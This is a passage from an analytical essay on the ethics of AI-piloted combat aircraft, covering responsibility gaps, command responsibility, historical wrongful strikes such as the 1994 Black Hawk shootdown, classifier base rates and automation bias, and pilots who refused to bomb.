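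*Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, published by The Strategy Bridge, argues that people can still respect those they kill when they act on a machine's recommendation. By that standard, it is acceptable for an AI to fly the aircraft while a human fires the weapons. But if the pilot's approval is only nominal, it makes little difference to the respect or mercy that the victims receive.

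### Who is at the other end

If an autonomous jet shoots down another uncrewed jet, nobody dies unless the wreckage hits someone, so there is nobody whose life could be spared or dignity violated. Simpson and Müller list air-to-air combat among the clearest cases in which autonomous weapons could meet the conditions they set on risk. As air forces buy more uncrewed fighters, a larger share of air combat may be between uncrewed aircraft. The moral danger is that the software will mistake a crewed aircraft for an uncrewed one.

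All the arguments apply to shooting down a crewed fighter, because there is a person in it. But a pilot who fires at a radar contact 40 miles away can't see her enemy's face and knows little about him beyond the type of aircraft he is probably flying. She can still decide to let him go, but she has little chance to feel pity for him. Replacing her with software therefore loses less than it would at close range, where she might see that he was wounded or trying to escape.

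The case for autonomy is stronger still if the person targeted is about to attack. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) contrasts an autonomous weapon that hunts individual fighters in a crowded city with one that protects a ship from approaching strike aircraft. If the second weapon fires too late, sailors may die. Anyone who would forbid it to fire has to hold that the attacking pilot's interest in having a person decide to kill him matters more than the sailors' lives.

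When the targets are on the ground, a person watching them is more likely to notice something that ought to change the decision. A remote crew may see a soldier help a wounded man or play with a dog. Leveringhaus doubts that a machine could ever reliably tell combatants from civilians, and expects armies to direct autonomous weapons at objects such as tanks and radar stations instead. This would make mistakes less common, but it wouldn't answer the objections from respect or mercy, because tanks and radar stations have crews, and a commander who sends a jet to attack only equipment knows that it will kill people.

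### If an AI could act for moral reasons

Nobody knows whether an AI could ever understand what death means to a person and choose to kill or spare him on that basis. A persuasive explanation after each shot would not be enough, since software might produce one without having acted on the reasons it gives.

If an AI pilot were a moral agent, the argument from right reasons would fail, because it assumes that software has no reasons in mind. The argument from mercy would also fail, provided that the air force allowed the AI to hold its fire. So would Sparrow's original argument, since a moral agent could have the relationship with an enemy that he thinks today's software lacks. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, recasts the dignity objection as an objection to violence by non-conscious things against conscious beings, and that version would fail if the AI were conscious.

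Two objections could still hold even if a machine could feel pity. One is the principle that only humans should make life-and-death decisions. No improvement in the AI would satisfy it, though its defenders would then have to explain what makes humans so special. The other is Sparrow's argument from convention, which could hold for as long as people felt that being killed by a machine was degrading.

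Such an AI would also weaken the case for using uncrewed aircraft. Simpson and Müller note that, in Sparrow's view, a machine with full moral agency would have a life that mattered morally, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would put one such life at risk instead of another. Under Strawser's principle, the air force would then need a good reason to put the AI in danger.

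## Who answers for a wrongful killing

No AI pilot flying today is a moral agent, so when one kills the wrong people, either a human answers for it or nobody does. In the radar strike, suppose a commander told an autonomous jet to hold fire if a vehicle was within fifty metres, but the software failed to detect the car and the bomb killed a family of four. The commander gave a sensible order, the engineers tested the software and disclosed its error rate, and nobody was watching when the jet attacked. Many people feel that somebody must be to blame for those deaths, and some of them want a pilot aboard so that there is always a person who can be held responsible.

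### Sparrow's process of elimination

The best-known argument that there may be nobody to blame comes from Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft under AI control that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The software makes no error. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that killing them would frighten other soldiers. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow looks for someone to charge and eliminates the candidates:

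1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody we can fairly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It is unfair to hold people responsible for outcomes they could neither control nor predict.
3. The more autonomous a weapon is, the less its programmers can control or predict what it does.
4. The commander who sends it doesn't control its choice of target either, because his orders influence what it does without determining it.
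5. Nobody can hold a machine responsible unless it is possible to punish it, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer, which machines will lack for the foreseeable future.
6. So once a weapon is autonomous enough, nobody is responsible for what it does, and it is wrong to use it.

The second step contains two conditions that philosophers usually separate: someone is responsible for an outcome only if it was up to her whether it happened (the *control condition*), and only if she knew, or should have known, that her action might lead to it (the *foresight condition*).

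Sparrow accepts that programmers are to blame if they were negligent, though not if they warned the buyer about a fault and the buyer used the weapon anyway. He holds commanders responsible for the mistakes of existing autonomous weapons, just as they are responsible when a long-range artillery shell lands in the wrong place. He thinks blaming the commander becomes unfair once a weapon really chooses its own targets. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own choices that their commanders don't control them, but understand too little to be blamed.

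His first premise is that respect for our enemies requires somebody to accept responsibility for killing them. He thinks their relatives are also entitled to know who is responsible and why they were killed. He accepts that war will always include some accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that make them normal.

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, point out that Sparrow's argument covers very few machines, because the weapon has to be sophisticated enough to set its own goals but unable to feel anything. A jet that fails to detect a car because of the limits of its sensors or software hasn't set its own goal, so Sparrow's full argument doesn't apply to the family's deaths, which are much more like deaths from a stray shell.

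A weaker version of this argument does apply, because software can behave in ways its commander didn't expect even if it has no goals of its own. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), legal responsibility requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and these are hard to prove if the machine behaved unpredictably.

### Answering for a risk

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich accepts that responsibility requires control, but thinks Sparrow overlooks something the commander controls. Under Himmelreich's strict test, a commander controls an outcome if she could give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would happen if she gave the order and would not happen if she didn't.

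By this test, the commander did not control whether this particular family died, because in many similar situations the software would have detected the car or the jet would have found a different radar. But without her order, no armed jet would have been above the road, so she controlled whether anyone faced the risk. Himmelreich thinks this is enough control to make her responsible for taking the risk, though not for the particular deaths.

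He supports this with the example of a killer who has two people at his mercy and switches on a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer doesn't control which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. The killer meant to do harm, though, and the commander did not. So Himmelreich adds a second example, in which the commander of a mountain rescue knowingly sends rangers into danger to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die. The rescue commander may have made the right decision, but people can still ask her to explain it, and perhaps to apologise.

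The foresight condition is easier to meet. Everyone knows that weapons sometimes hit the wrong target, and an air force that tests its jets will have an estimate of how often. Suppose a jet attacks a wrong target once in 1,000 missions. If the errors are independent, a commander who orders 500 missions has about a 39% chance of at least one such attack. She can foresee that possibility even though she doesn't know who will die.

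This answers much of Sparrow's complaint, because the commander can tell the relatives why the jet was there and what risk she accepted. But Himmelreich distinguishes being *answerable*, which means owing people an explanation, from being *blameworthy*, which depends on whether the commander was reckless or negligent. If the risk was reasonable, she is answerable for it, but nobody is to blame for the deaths.

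Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* argues that the problem can be solved by looking beyond the individual commander to the military chain of command. This is realistic, since many people contribute to any strike, but it can also make it easier for each of them to evade responsibility. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe strikes after which the analyst blames the commander for demanding an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander blames the intelligence. If an AI had piloted the aircraft, both could blame it too.

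### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible, but they think somebody could volunteer. A senior officer or politician would sign what they call a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the autonomous weapons did, even if only the agreement connected him to it. This responsibility would come with a prestigious job. Champagne and Tonkens admit that blaming the volunteer resembles scapegoating, and they rely on his informed consent to make it fair.

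Consent might make it fair to punish the general, as it is fair to make a guarantor pay a friend's debt, but it can't make him guilty. A mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence has not committed his burglary. The agreement might still save lives, but only if the general believes that somebody would enforce it. A general who expected to go to prison for the software's mistakes would want to see the test results before he signed.

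Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, wants people to know much more about what they are signing. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients say how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide for themselves. Commanders would work with an autonomous system in trials and simulations, then sign an *advance control directive* before a mission to authorise particular actions by the system. If the system acts too fast for people to follow, the simulation would be slowed so they could examine each decision.

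The comparison with medicine is imperfect because a patient decides about her own body, whereas a commander would accept risks on behalf of strangers on a road. The commander's signature therefore doesn't show that the risk was acceptable. Devitt also leaves open whether these systems will be predictable enough to meet legal and ethical concerns.

But a good directive would help anyone investigating the family's deaths to judge the commander's decision, whereas one that set no limits would show only whom to punish. She would look reckless if the directive showed that she knew the software missed one vehicle in fifty and sent the jet to a busy road anyway, but unlucky if it showed that she had expected an empty road and had good reasons to.

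### What the law requires

*Command responsibility* is the legal principle that commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes, even crimes they didn't order. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable if she had effective control over the forces, knew or in the circumstances should have known that they were committing crimes or about to commit them, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or have them investigated.

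The knowledge requirement protects a commander whose troops do something terrible without warning, but not one who ignored reports of earlier killings. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the most pressing ethical danger of military AI is that commanders will use it as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgement. The words "should have known" offer some protection against that, because a commander can't easily excuse herself by saying she never asked how often the software fails.

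But the principle is hard to apply to an AI pilot, because it requires a subordinate who has committed a crime. A jet is a weapon, not a subordinate, and its software has no criminal intent. A prosecutor would probably have to treat the attack as the commander's own and show what she intended or knew. Bo says that war crimes in the conduct of hostilities currently require direct intent, but expects the law to focus increasingly on which risks people knew about and whether they failed to supervise the system. When Bo wrote in 2025, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

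Kevin Jon Heller, a specialist in international criminal law, replies that the same gap already exists for human soldiers. If a pilot bombs the family's car because she honestly mistakes it for a missile launcher, she has probably committed no war crime. Heller thinks a gap due to autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the present one. Bo agrees that the gap exists but objects to treating it as inevitable, because killings called "mistakes" may result from failures that an armed force could have prevented.

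Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, asks what the moral objection would be if machines' unpredictable errors killed fewer civilians than people's errors. He says any state that wants to use an autonomous weapon must first show that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would in the same situation, and he thinks machines may pass this test first in air and sea combat.

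Suppose human pilots would kill ten civilians by mistake, two of them through negligence, while software would kill four, with nobody to blame. It would be strange to choose the ten deaths so that someone could be blamed for two of them. Nobody has shown that the real numbers look like this, but the example suggests that having someone to blame can't be worth very many lives.

In "War Torts" (2022), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes that states should instead pay for the civilian harm they cause in war, whether or not the attack was lawful. A *tort* is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Surviving relatives wouldn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. Crootof says the law of armed conflict has "a built-in accountability gap", since it gives civilians no individual remedy for harm in war.

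Britain's government sees less need for new rules. *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?* quotes its statement to the UN, which says there is no gap in how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons because the law already regulates every kind of weapon. That may be true of the duties states owe, but it doesn't get the relatives any money after a lawful attack.

Compensation without fault would also give governments a financial reason to buy reliable software. It would not satisfy relatives who want to see somebody in court. Since a state would owe the same amount whether a pilot or software dropped the bomb, this remedy is no reason to keep a pilot aboard.

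### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when a system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and the people who built it. Elish found examples in aviation, where investigators and the public kept blaming pilots even as automation took over more of the flying.

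A pilot who directs CCA could easily end up in this position. Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, imagine an attack pilot whose sensor drones classify a convoy as a military target. She attacks it, but the convoy is full of refugees. Sparrow raised the same problem in 2007 when he asked whether we could hold a fighter pilot responsible if she relied on an AI system to tell friend from foe and it was wrong.

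According to Devitt (2022), a person is morally blameworthy only if she understands the situation, can intervene, and is free to make her own decision. Someone with false information is not to blame unless her ignorance is her own fault. Devitt nevertheless expects society to punish operators, because people want somebody to be accountable and the designers are further away. She calls such operators "cooked apples", good people whose employers have put them in impossible conditions.

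Suppose an F-22 pilot is evading a missile when an FQ-44A sends her a request to fire. She has four seconds to decide and only a symbol on a screen to go on. If she approves and the target is an airliner, the recording will show that a human authorised the shot. But she didn't understand the situation and had no real chance to find out more, so most of the blame belongs to whoever gave her that job. She would bear more of the blame if she had a minute and clear video but didn't look at it, or if she ignored a warning that airliners were nearby.

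Operators who approve an AI system's targets may have little time to check them. Bo cites a report by +972 Magazine on Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used to mark people as targets in Gaza. One source said that staff typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male.

Daniel Cook of the Australian Defence Force regards an accountable pilot as the only likely solution. In *The Future Combat Pilot* (2023), he points out that nobody is going to put an aircraft on trial, and he would prefer the accountable person to be close to the fighting. He also says the pilot must be in a position to stop a wrong action. But he expects future aircraft to detect a threat and launch a weapon within milliseconds, too fast for a person to intervene, and he worries that pilots with little to do may fall asleep. If he is right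 about the speed, a pilot couldn't stop a wrongful launch even from the cockpit, and she would be a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for something she couldn't control.

### Three strikes and their official outcomes

The claim that a pilot gives us someone to hold to account also needs testing against what armed forces have done after killing the wrong people. In two of the three American strikes below, the people who fired were aboard the aircraft.

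| Strike | Who fired | Deaths | Official finding | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnak Farm, Afghanistan, April 2002 | The pilot of an F-16 | 4 Canadian soldiers | Dereliction of duty by the pilot | A reprimand and a fine of $5,672 for the pilot; a reprimand for his flight leader |
| Kunduz hospital, Afghanistan, October 2015 | The crew aboard an AC-130 gunship | 42 people, including patients and staff | Breaches of the rules of engagement and the law of war, but no war crime, because the crew did not know it was a hospital | Administrative discipline for 16 people; no criminal charges |
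| Kabul, August 2021 | A remote crew, with a Reaper drone | 10 civilians, including 7 children | An honest mistake that broke no law | None |

At Tarnak Farm, Major Harry Schmidt saw gunfire from what turned out to be a Canadian training exercise. He asked to fire his cannon, and a controller told him to hold fire. Schmidt then declared he was acting in self-defence and dropped a laser-guided bomb. The US Air Force charged Schmidt and his flight leader with manslaughter but later dropped those charges, and a general dealt with Schmidt's case without a court-martial.

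The gunship's crew at Kunduz fired for about half an hour on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital, which they had mistaken for a nearby building they believed the Taliban held. In Kabul, American forces followed an aid worker's car for hours because they believed he was preparing a bombing. The Air Force's inspector general blamed the error on confirmation bias and poor communication, and the Pentagon decided not to discipline anyone.

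In these three strikes, the penalties get lighter as the people who fired become harder to single out. Someone who wants pilots in cockpits might see a pattern in this, but three strikes are very few, and they differ in other ways. Schmidt bombed after being told to hold fire, whereas the inspector general found no such defiance in Kabul. An allied government wanted answers about its soldiers killed at Tarnak Farm, and a famous charity demanded an independent inquiry into Kunduz, while the family in Kabul had much less influence.

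Even with a pilot aboard, the penalties were light compared with the deaths. Nobody went to prison for any of these strikes. After American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994, the only person court-martialed was an officer on a radar plane, who was acquitted. The Pentagon easily identified the people who carried out the Kabul strike but decided that none of them deserved punishment.

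The political scientist Neta Crawford, whose work Devitt discusses, thinks armed forces are too quick to explain civilian deaths as accidents or the fault of a few bad soldiers. She argues many of these deaths result from an organisation's rules, procedures and training. The communication failures at Kunduz and Kabul support her view. If she is right, having a pilot to punish may make things worse, because an air force can reprimand him and leave the procedures unchanged.

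### Blame, punishment and owning the act

People who want someone to answer for a killing may want any of three things. They may want a person who is *blameworthy* because she meant to do wrong or took a risk she should not have taken. They may want a person who is *punishable*, which requires a rule that covers what she did and an authority willing to enforce it. Or they may want somebody to *own* the act by accepting that she did it, explaining it and living with it.

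Someone can be one of these without the others. A negligent officer whose government protects him is blameworthy, but nobody will punish him. The general who signed the blank cheque can be punished even though he isn't to blame. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We don't blame him, but we would think something was wrong with him if he felt no worse about it than a bystander did.

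The best of the three reasons to want a human to decide is that someone can then own the act. An operator who approved the bomb can say "I killed them", even if she made an honest mistake. The commander of an autonomous jet may first hear about the car from a report. The commander can own the decision to send the jet, but that is less than the relatives may want. The operator doesn't have to be aboard to own the act, though, and the remote crew in the Kabul strike could own what they did as fully as the pilot at Tarnak Farm.

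More evidence could settle part of the dispute. With access to military files, researchers could compare how often pilots were disciplined after a few hundred wrongful strikes by crewed and remotely piloted aircraft, taking account of who died and whether anyone had disobeyed an order. If pilots aboard were no more likely to be disciplined than remote pilots, this argument for keeping people in the cockpit would fail. An air force could also plant mistakes in its exercises to test for automation bias, which would help show whether its CCA operators were likely to be moral crumple zones.

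Evidence can't settle whether justice requires someone to blame for every wrongful death. If it does, human pilots who make honest mistakes also fall short of that standard, and every war so far has too. If justice requires only that someone explain the risk and the state compensate the relatives, an air force could meet the standard even with an autonomous jet, provided it named the responsible people before the mission and made them answer in public afterwards.

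## Whether a pilot aboard makes better decisions to fire or refuse

Preventing a wrongful killing matters more than finding someone to answer for it. If pilots aboard their aircraft killed the wrong people less often than remote crews or software did, that would be a strong reason to keep them there. A pilot might prevent a wrongful killing by noticing that the target does not match her briefing, or by refusing an order she knows is wrong.

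### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, in clear weather, the pilots of two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The United States and its allies had banned Iraqi aircraft from the area to protect the Kurds, and the helicopters were carrying allied officers and Kurdish representatives. Both pilots had flown past the helicopters to look at them before firing.

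*Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes what went wrong. The fighters' radar detected two slow aircraft. To identify them, the pilots sent a coded signal that friendly aircraft are meant to answer automatically, but they got no reliable reply. They twice reported the contacts to an AWACS, a radar plane. Its crew knew that Black Hawks were in the area but didn't tell the pilots.

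Each pilot then made a single pass, so fast and at such a distance that he was unlikely to see the helicopters' markings. The leader reported seeing two Hinds, a Soviet-made helicopter that Iraq flew. The Black Hawks had fuel tanks on small wings, roughly where a Hind carries its weapons. The leader's wingman replied "Tally two", which he later said meant only that he could see two helicopters. The leader fired, then told the wingman to fire too.

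Air Force investigators blamed a chain of events. Commanders had given unclear guidance and had never properly integrated the Army's helicopter flights with the Air Force's operations. The AWACS crew then made mistakes, the lead pilot misidentified the helicopters, and the wingman failed to say that he couldn't confirm what they were. GAO added that the pilots should have reported the unknown aircraft to an officer on the AWACS who had the authority to stop the attack. Officials told GAO that the helicopters threatened nobody, so the pilots had no reason to hurry.

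People who want a pilot aboard often point out that a pilot can look out of the window. Over Iraq, looking made things worse because it led the flight leader to mistake an unidentified contact for a Hind helicopter. He later said he had been certain. A remote crew watching from a slow drone might have had time to notice the American flags on the fuel tanks.

But an AI pilot might have done no better. It would have depended on the same electronic reply, and the Air Force never established why the F-15s didn't receive it. One disaster also can't show how often pilots make such mistakes, and the operation's crews had flown more than 50,000 hours over three years without a major accident.

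### The bombs that Australian pilots didn't drop

Early in the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American commanders ordered an Australian F/A-18 Hornet away from escort duty to bomb a target. Greg Ansley reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that the jet left without dropping its bombs. A spokesman for Australia's armed forces, Brigadier Mike Hannan, said this was because the crew "could not positively identify the target". He added that rules are necessary but not enough to ensure that an air force obeys the law, because young pilots must make the final choice, often in a split second.

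A year later, a Sydney newspaper reported that this had happened many times. According to *Aussie Pilots Defied US* (2004), an anti-war blog post that quotes the newspaper, a pilot said each of the 14 Australian Hornet pilots had abandoned three or four bombing runs because what they found at the target didn't match their briefing. The newspaper put the total at up to 40, while the World Socialist Web Site (2004), retelling the same story, put it at over 40. The pilot's account implies a total between 42 and 56, so neither figure fits it very well.

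Even 40 would be a lot. The Australian War Memorial's *Australians in Iraq 2003* records 350 combat sorties over Iraq by the Hornets, so the pilots would have held back on about one in nine. Because some of those sorties were escort missions, they would have abandoned a higher proportion of their bombing runs.

These refusals are the best evidence here that a pilot at the scene can correct a bad briefing, though they would be stronger evidence if anyone had reported what was at the targets. Some of the refusals may have spared families, and others may have spared Iraqi soldiers who went on to kill somebody else. The newspaper couldn't establish whether American pilots later bombed the same places.

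It is also unclear how much being in the cockpit contributed to the Australian pilots' refusals. Ansley explains that Australia had stricter rules than the United States because it had ratified more treaties. American pilots were in cockpits too, so if the Australians really did refuse more often, their rules and training are a better explanation than their presence in the aircraft.

Australia later gave people outside the aircraft the power to stop an attack as well. Stuart (2014) describes two "red card" holders who could abort Australian strikes on Islamic State, and says they had already done so a couple of times. The pilots could abort too, and one said "your best bomb could be the bomb you don't drop".

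By 2016 some pilots in that campaign had little to decide about their targets. Air Commodore Gordon commanded the Australian air task group and flew missions himself. He told the Australian Department of Defence (2025) that other people had already identified and authorised the targets, so pilots didn't think much about choosing the right one and worried instead about entering the numbers correctly. A pilot in that position contributes less to the decision than an analyst on the ground who has studied the target all week.

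### What soldiers on the ground want overhead

Soldiers who call in air strikes depend on the pilot's judgement, because a misplaced bomb may kill them. The political scientists Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed and interviewed American ground controllers and observers who do this job, and found that these troops strongly preferred crewed aircraft to remotely piloted ones, especially when friendly forces were under fire. Many controllers trusted a pilot overhead to understand the fight and share their urgency.

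Their trust deserves some weight, since they had worked with aircrew when it mattered, but a preference doesn't measure accuracy. A controller may feel safer with a pilot above him because she makes fewer mistakes, because her jet arrives faster and carries more weapons than a Reaper, or because he is used to working with pilots. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare similar requests for help and count how often each kind of aircraft hit the right place in time.

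The controllers were also comparing pilots aboard with pilots on the ground, so their doubts about remote crews don't show how they would rate an AI pilot. It would be surprising, though, if they trusted an AI pilot more than a remote crew.

### How software misidentifies a target

An AI pilot that chose targets would need a classifier, which is software that sorts what the sensors detect into categories such as "fighter" or "airliner", usually after training on many examples. A simple classifier can use only the categories it has. If its training pictures included Hinds with weapons on their wings but no Black Hawks with fuel tanks on theirs, it could mistake a Black Hawk for a Hind as confidently as the F-15 leader did.

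Engineers can add a category for unknown objects, but the software must then detect that an object is unfamiliar, which is hardest when it closely resembles a familiar one. The simulated dogfights of 2020 didn't test how well AI responds to unexpected situations in combat, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-affiliated centre in Germany, says this remains to be seen.

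Enemies will also try to deceive an AI pilot. They might build a decoy that looks like a missile launcher, or make a bomber transmit an airliner's identification code. People fall for such tricks too, but they don't all fall for the same ones. If an enemy captured one FQ-44A and found a disguise that fooled its software, the disguise might fool every other jet running the same version.

Corrections can spread just as widely. David Whetham and Kenneth Payne, who study war at King's College London, argue in Defence in Depth that linked machines could all learn from one machine's mistake almost immediately and never repeat it. After the Black Hawk shootdown, by contrast, the Air Force had to retrain its crews, and the task force painted white stripes on the helicopters' rotor blades so that pilots could recognise them.

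Software has already contributed to a fatal misidentification. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait as an incoming anti-radar missile. The soldiers operating the battery had very little time to check. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

### Why 99% accuracy may not be enough

Suppose 1,000 aircraft cross an area in a month and ten of them are hostile. A classifier correctly identifies 99% of the hostile aircraft and 99% of the others. About half of the aircraft it flags as hostile will not be hostile, although most people would expect it to be right nearly every time.

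| | Hostile | Not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft crossing the area | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Flagged as hostile | 9.9 | 9.9 | 19.8 |
| Not flagged | 0.1 | 980.1 | 980.2 |

The classifier makes a mistake about only one harmless aircraft in 100, but there are 99 times as many harmless aircraft as hostile ones. The share of aircraft that are hostile before anyone checks them is called the *base rate*. If the base rate is *h* and the classifier is right about a proportion *a* of each kind, the proportion of flagged aircraft that really are hostile is

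*ah* / (*ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)).

With *a* at 0.99 and *h* at 0.01, this comes to one half. If half of the aircraft were hostile, the same classifier would be right about 99% of those it flagged. An air force could test its software in a simulated battle full of enemy fighters, get excellent results, and then send it to patrol an air route where half the aircraft it flagged would be harmless. To be right about 99% of the aircraft it flagged there, the software would have to mistake no more than about one in 9,900 harmless aircraft for an enemy.

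The same arithmetic applies to pilots. Allied helicopters had made about 1,400 flights in the Iraqi no-fly zone in three years, so an unknown helicopter there was quite likely to be friendly. A quick look at 450 knots did not give the F-15 leader the very strong evidence he needed to conclude otherwise.

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If a person with the same 99% accuracy examined the 19.8 flagged aircraft without relying on anything the software had used, she would clear nearly all of the harmless ones, and about 99% of those still marked for attack would be hostile. But second checks are seldom that independent. The F-15 wingman had already heard his leader say "Hinds" when he made his own pass. Someone who approves an attack after seeing only the software's symbol does little to check whether the software was right.

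### Whether people notice when the software is wrong

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, for automation bias in May 2025. Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who presented the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons.

The cadets had seven or ten seconds to look at each of ten pictures of aircraft and decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each one was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answers. The researchers described the adviser either as an AI or as a human analyst, and either as extensively tested or as still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all 25 or younger with some university education, who had done the same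 task in 2022.

On the easier pictures, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, according to the researchers' statistical model. The cadets were more willing to change their answers if they thought the adviser had been extensively tested.

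This is encouraging for anyone who wants a human to check an AI pilot's targets, because it suggests that some people can resist bad advice. But the cadets' training may not have made the difference. They identified 77% of the practice pictures correctly, while the public identified 52%, little better than chance. The statistical model adjusts for this difference, but people who are good at a task may also trust themselves for reasons that a short practice round doesn't measure.

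The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. But people can make the opposite mistake to automation bias and reject correct advice. According to Kahn and colleagues, the USS Vincennes' combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification.

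The cadets weren't flying jets, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Their adviser was also wrong so often that they had good reason to be suspicious. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate. The operator of an AI that was right about 99 targets out of 100 might therefore fail to notice its mistake on the hundredth.

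Being aboard protects only partly against this. A fighter pilot, like a remote operator, usually sees a distant aircraft as a symbol on a screen. At close range she can check the symbol against what she sees outside, if she isn't too busy flying or directing other jets.

### Software that overrides the pilot

In some emergencies, software should overrule the pilot. Since 2014, F-16s have carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which takes control if the jet is about to hit the ground. The pilot may have blacked out in a hard turn or be concentrating on something else. The software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) reports that the system had saved 13 pilots in 12 F-16s.

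The system's designers ranked its aims as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", which puts its main purpose last. It activates only after a competent pilot would have pulled up, so that it doesn't interrupt a deliberate low pass. The designers had good reason to be this cautious, since one pilot mentioned by Hobbs and Li expected that pilots would turn the system off after it made a single mistake. The system uses no machine learning and is simple enough for the pilot to understand what it does.

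Letting software overrule pilots to avoid a crash into the ground doesn't justify letting it overrule them about whom to kill. Almost every pilot wants to avoid the ground, and engineers can measure how close it is. Pulling up unnecessarily may ruin an attack, but it rarely hurts anyone. Bombing the radar beside the road involves a disputed judgement about what the radar is worth, and a mistake can't be undone.

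The Joint Air Power Competence Centre asks whether an AI should fire the weapons if its own manoeuvre has made the pilot unconscious. Her presence can't make the shot a human choice, because an unconscious pilot makes no decisions. The AI should save her life, but an air force that wouldn't let it choose targets in an empty jet shouldn't let it choose them while she is unconscious.

The collision system is a better model for software that stops a shot. Software could block an F-15 from launching a missile at an aircraft that was sending a valid friendly code, even if the pilot was certain he had seen a Hind. This wouldn't have saved the Black Hawks unless the fighters had received the code, and an enemy could copy the code to protect himself. But wrongly holding fire is often less serious than wrongly firing, so an air force could reasonably give software a veto long before trusting it to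 attack.

### Better sensors and a higher standard

Uncrewed jets might also improve the judgement of the pilots who fly with them. In the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), the legal researcher Davit Khachatryan imagines collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) flying ahead of a crewed fighter to find the enemy's radars and draw its missiles. A pilot who doesn't have to dodge missiles has more time to check for civilians and to call off the attack.

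Khachatryan argues that she would then be held to a higher legal standard. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and they are judged by the information reasonably available to them at the time. A pilot who bombs the radar while evading a missile may have had no way of knowing about the car. If an FQ-44A has been sending her clear video of the road for five minutes, she should know about the car, and a mistake that would otherwise have been excusable may be negligence.

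This seems right, and the same reasoning applies to a remote crew. A crew that has watched a house all morning has less excuse for failing to notice the children there than a pilot who flew over it once. So an air force that takes its pilots out of danger can no longer use that danger to excuse their mistakes.

The law may require a pilot to use everything her jets send her, even though directing several of them leaves her only seconds to look. Khachatryan wants records of what she saw and when the system warned her, so that investigators can tell whether she ignored the car or never had a chance to see it. He also wants anyone who claims that CCA will improve pilots' decisions to prove it in trials with jamming, decoys and civilians nearby. Until such trials are done, his argument is more convincing about what the law will require of pilots than about whether they will be able to do it.

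### Pilots who refused

A pilot may fully understand what she has been told to bomb and still have to decide whether to do it. The three most cited cases show different ways of refusing.

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers murdered several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a US Army helicopter pilot, saw the bodies from the air. He landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers who were hiding, and told his crew to shoot the soldiers if they fired on the villagers. He then persuaded other helicopter pilots to fly the villagers to safety, and his reports helped stop the killing.

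Thompson is the strongest example of why having a person there can matter. A drone crew could have reported the massacre, but they couldn't have stood in front of the villagers. But nobody had ordered Thompson to shoot them, so he was stopping other people's crime rather than refusing to commit one himself. He was also flying a helicopter, and a fighter pilot couldn't have landed in a rice field.

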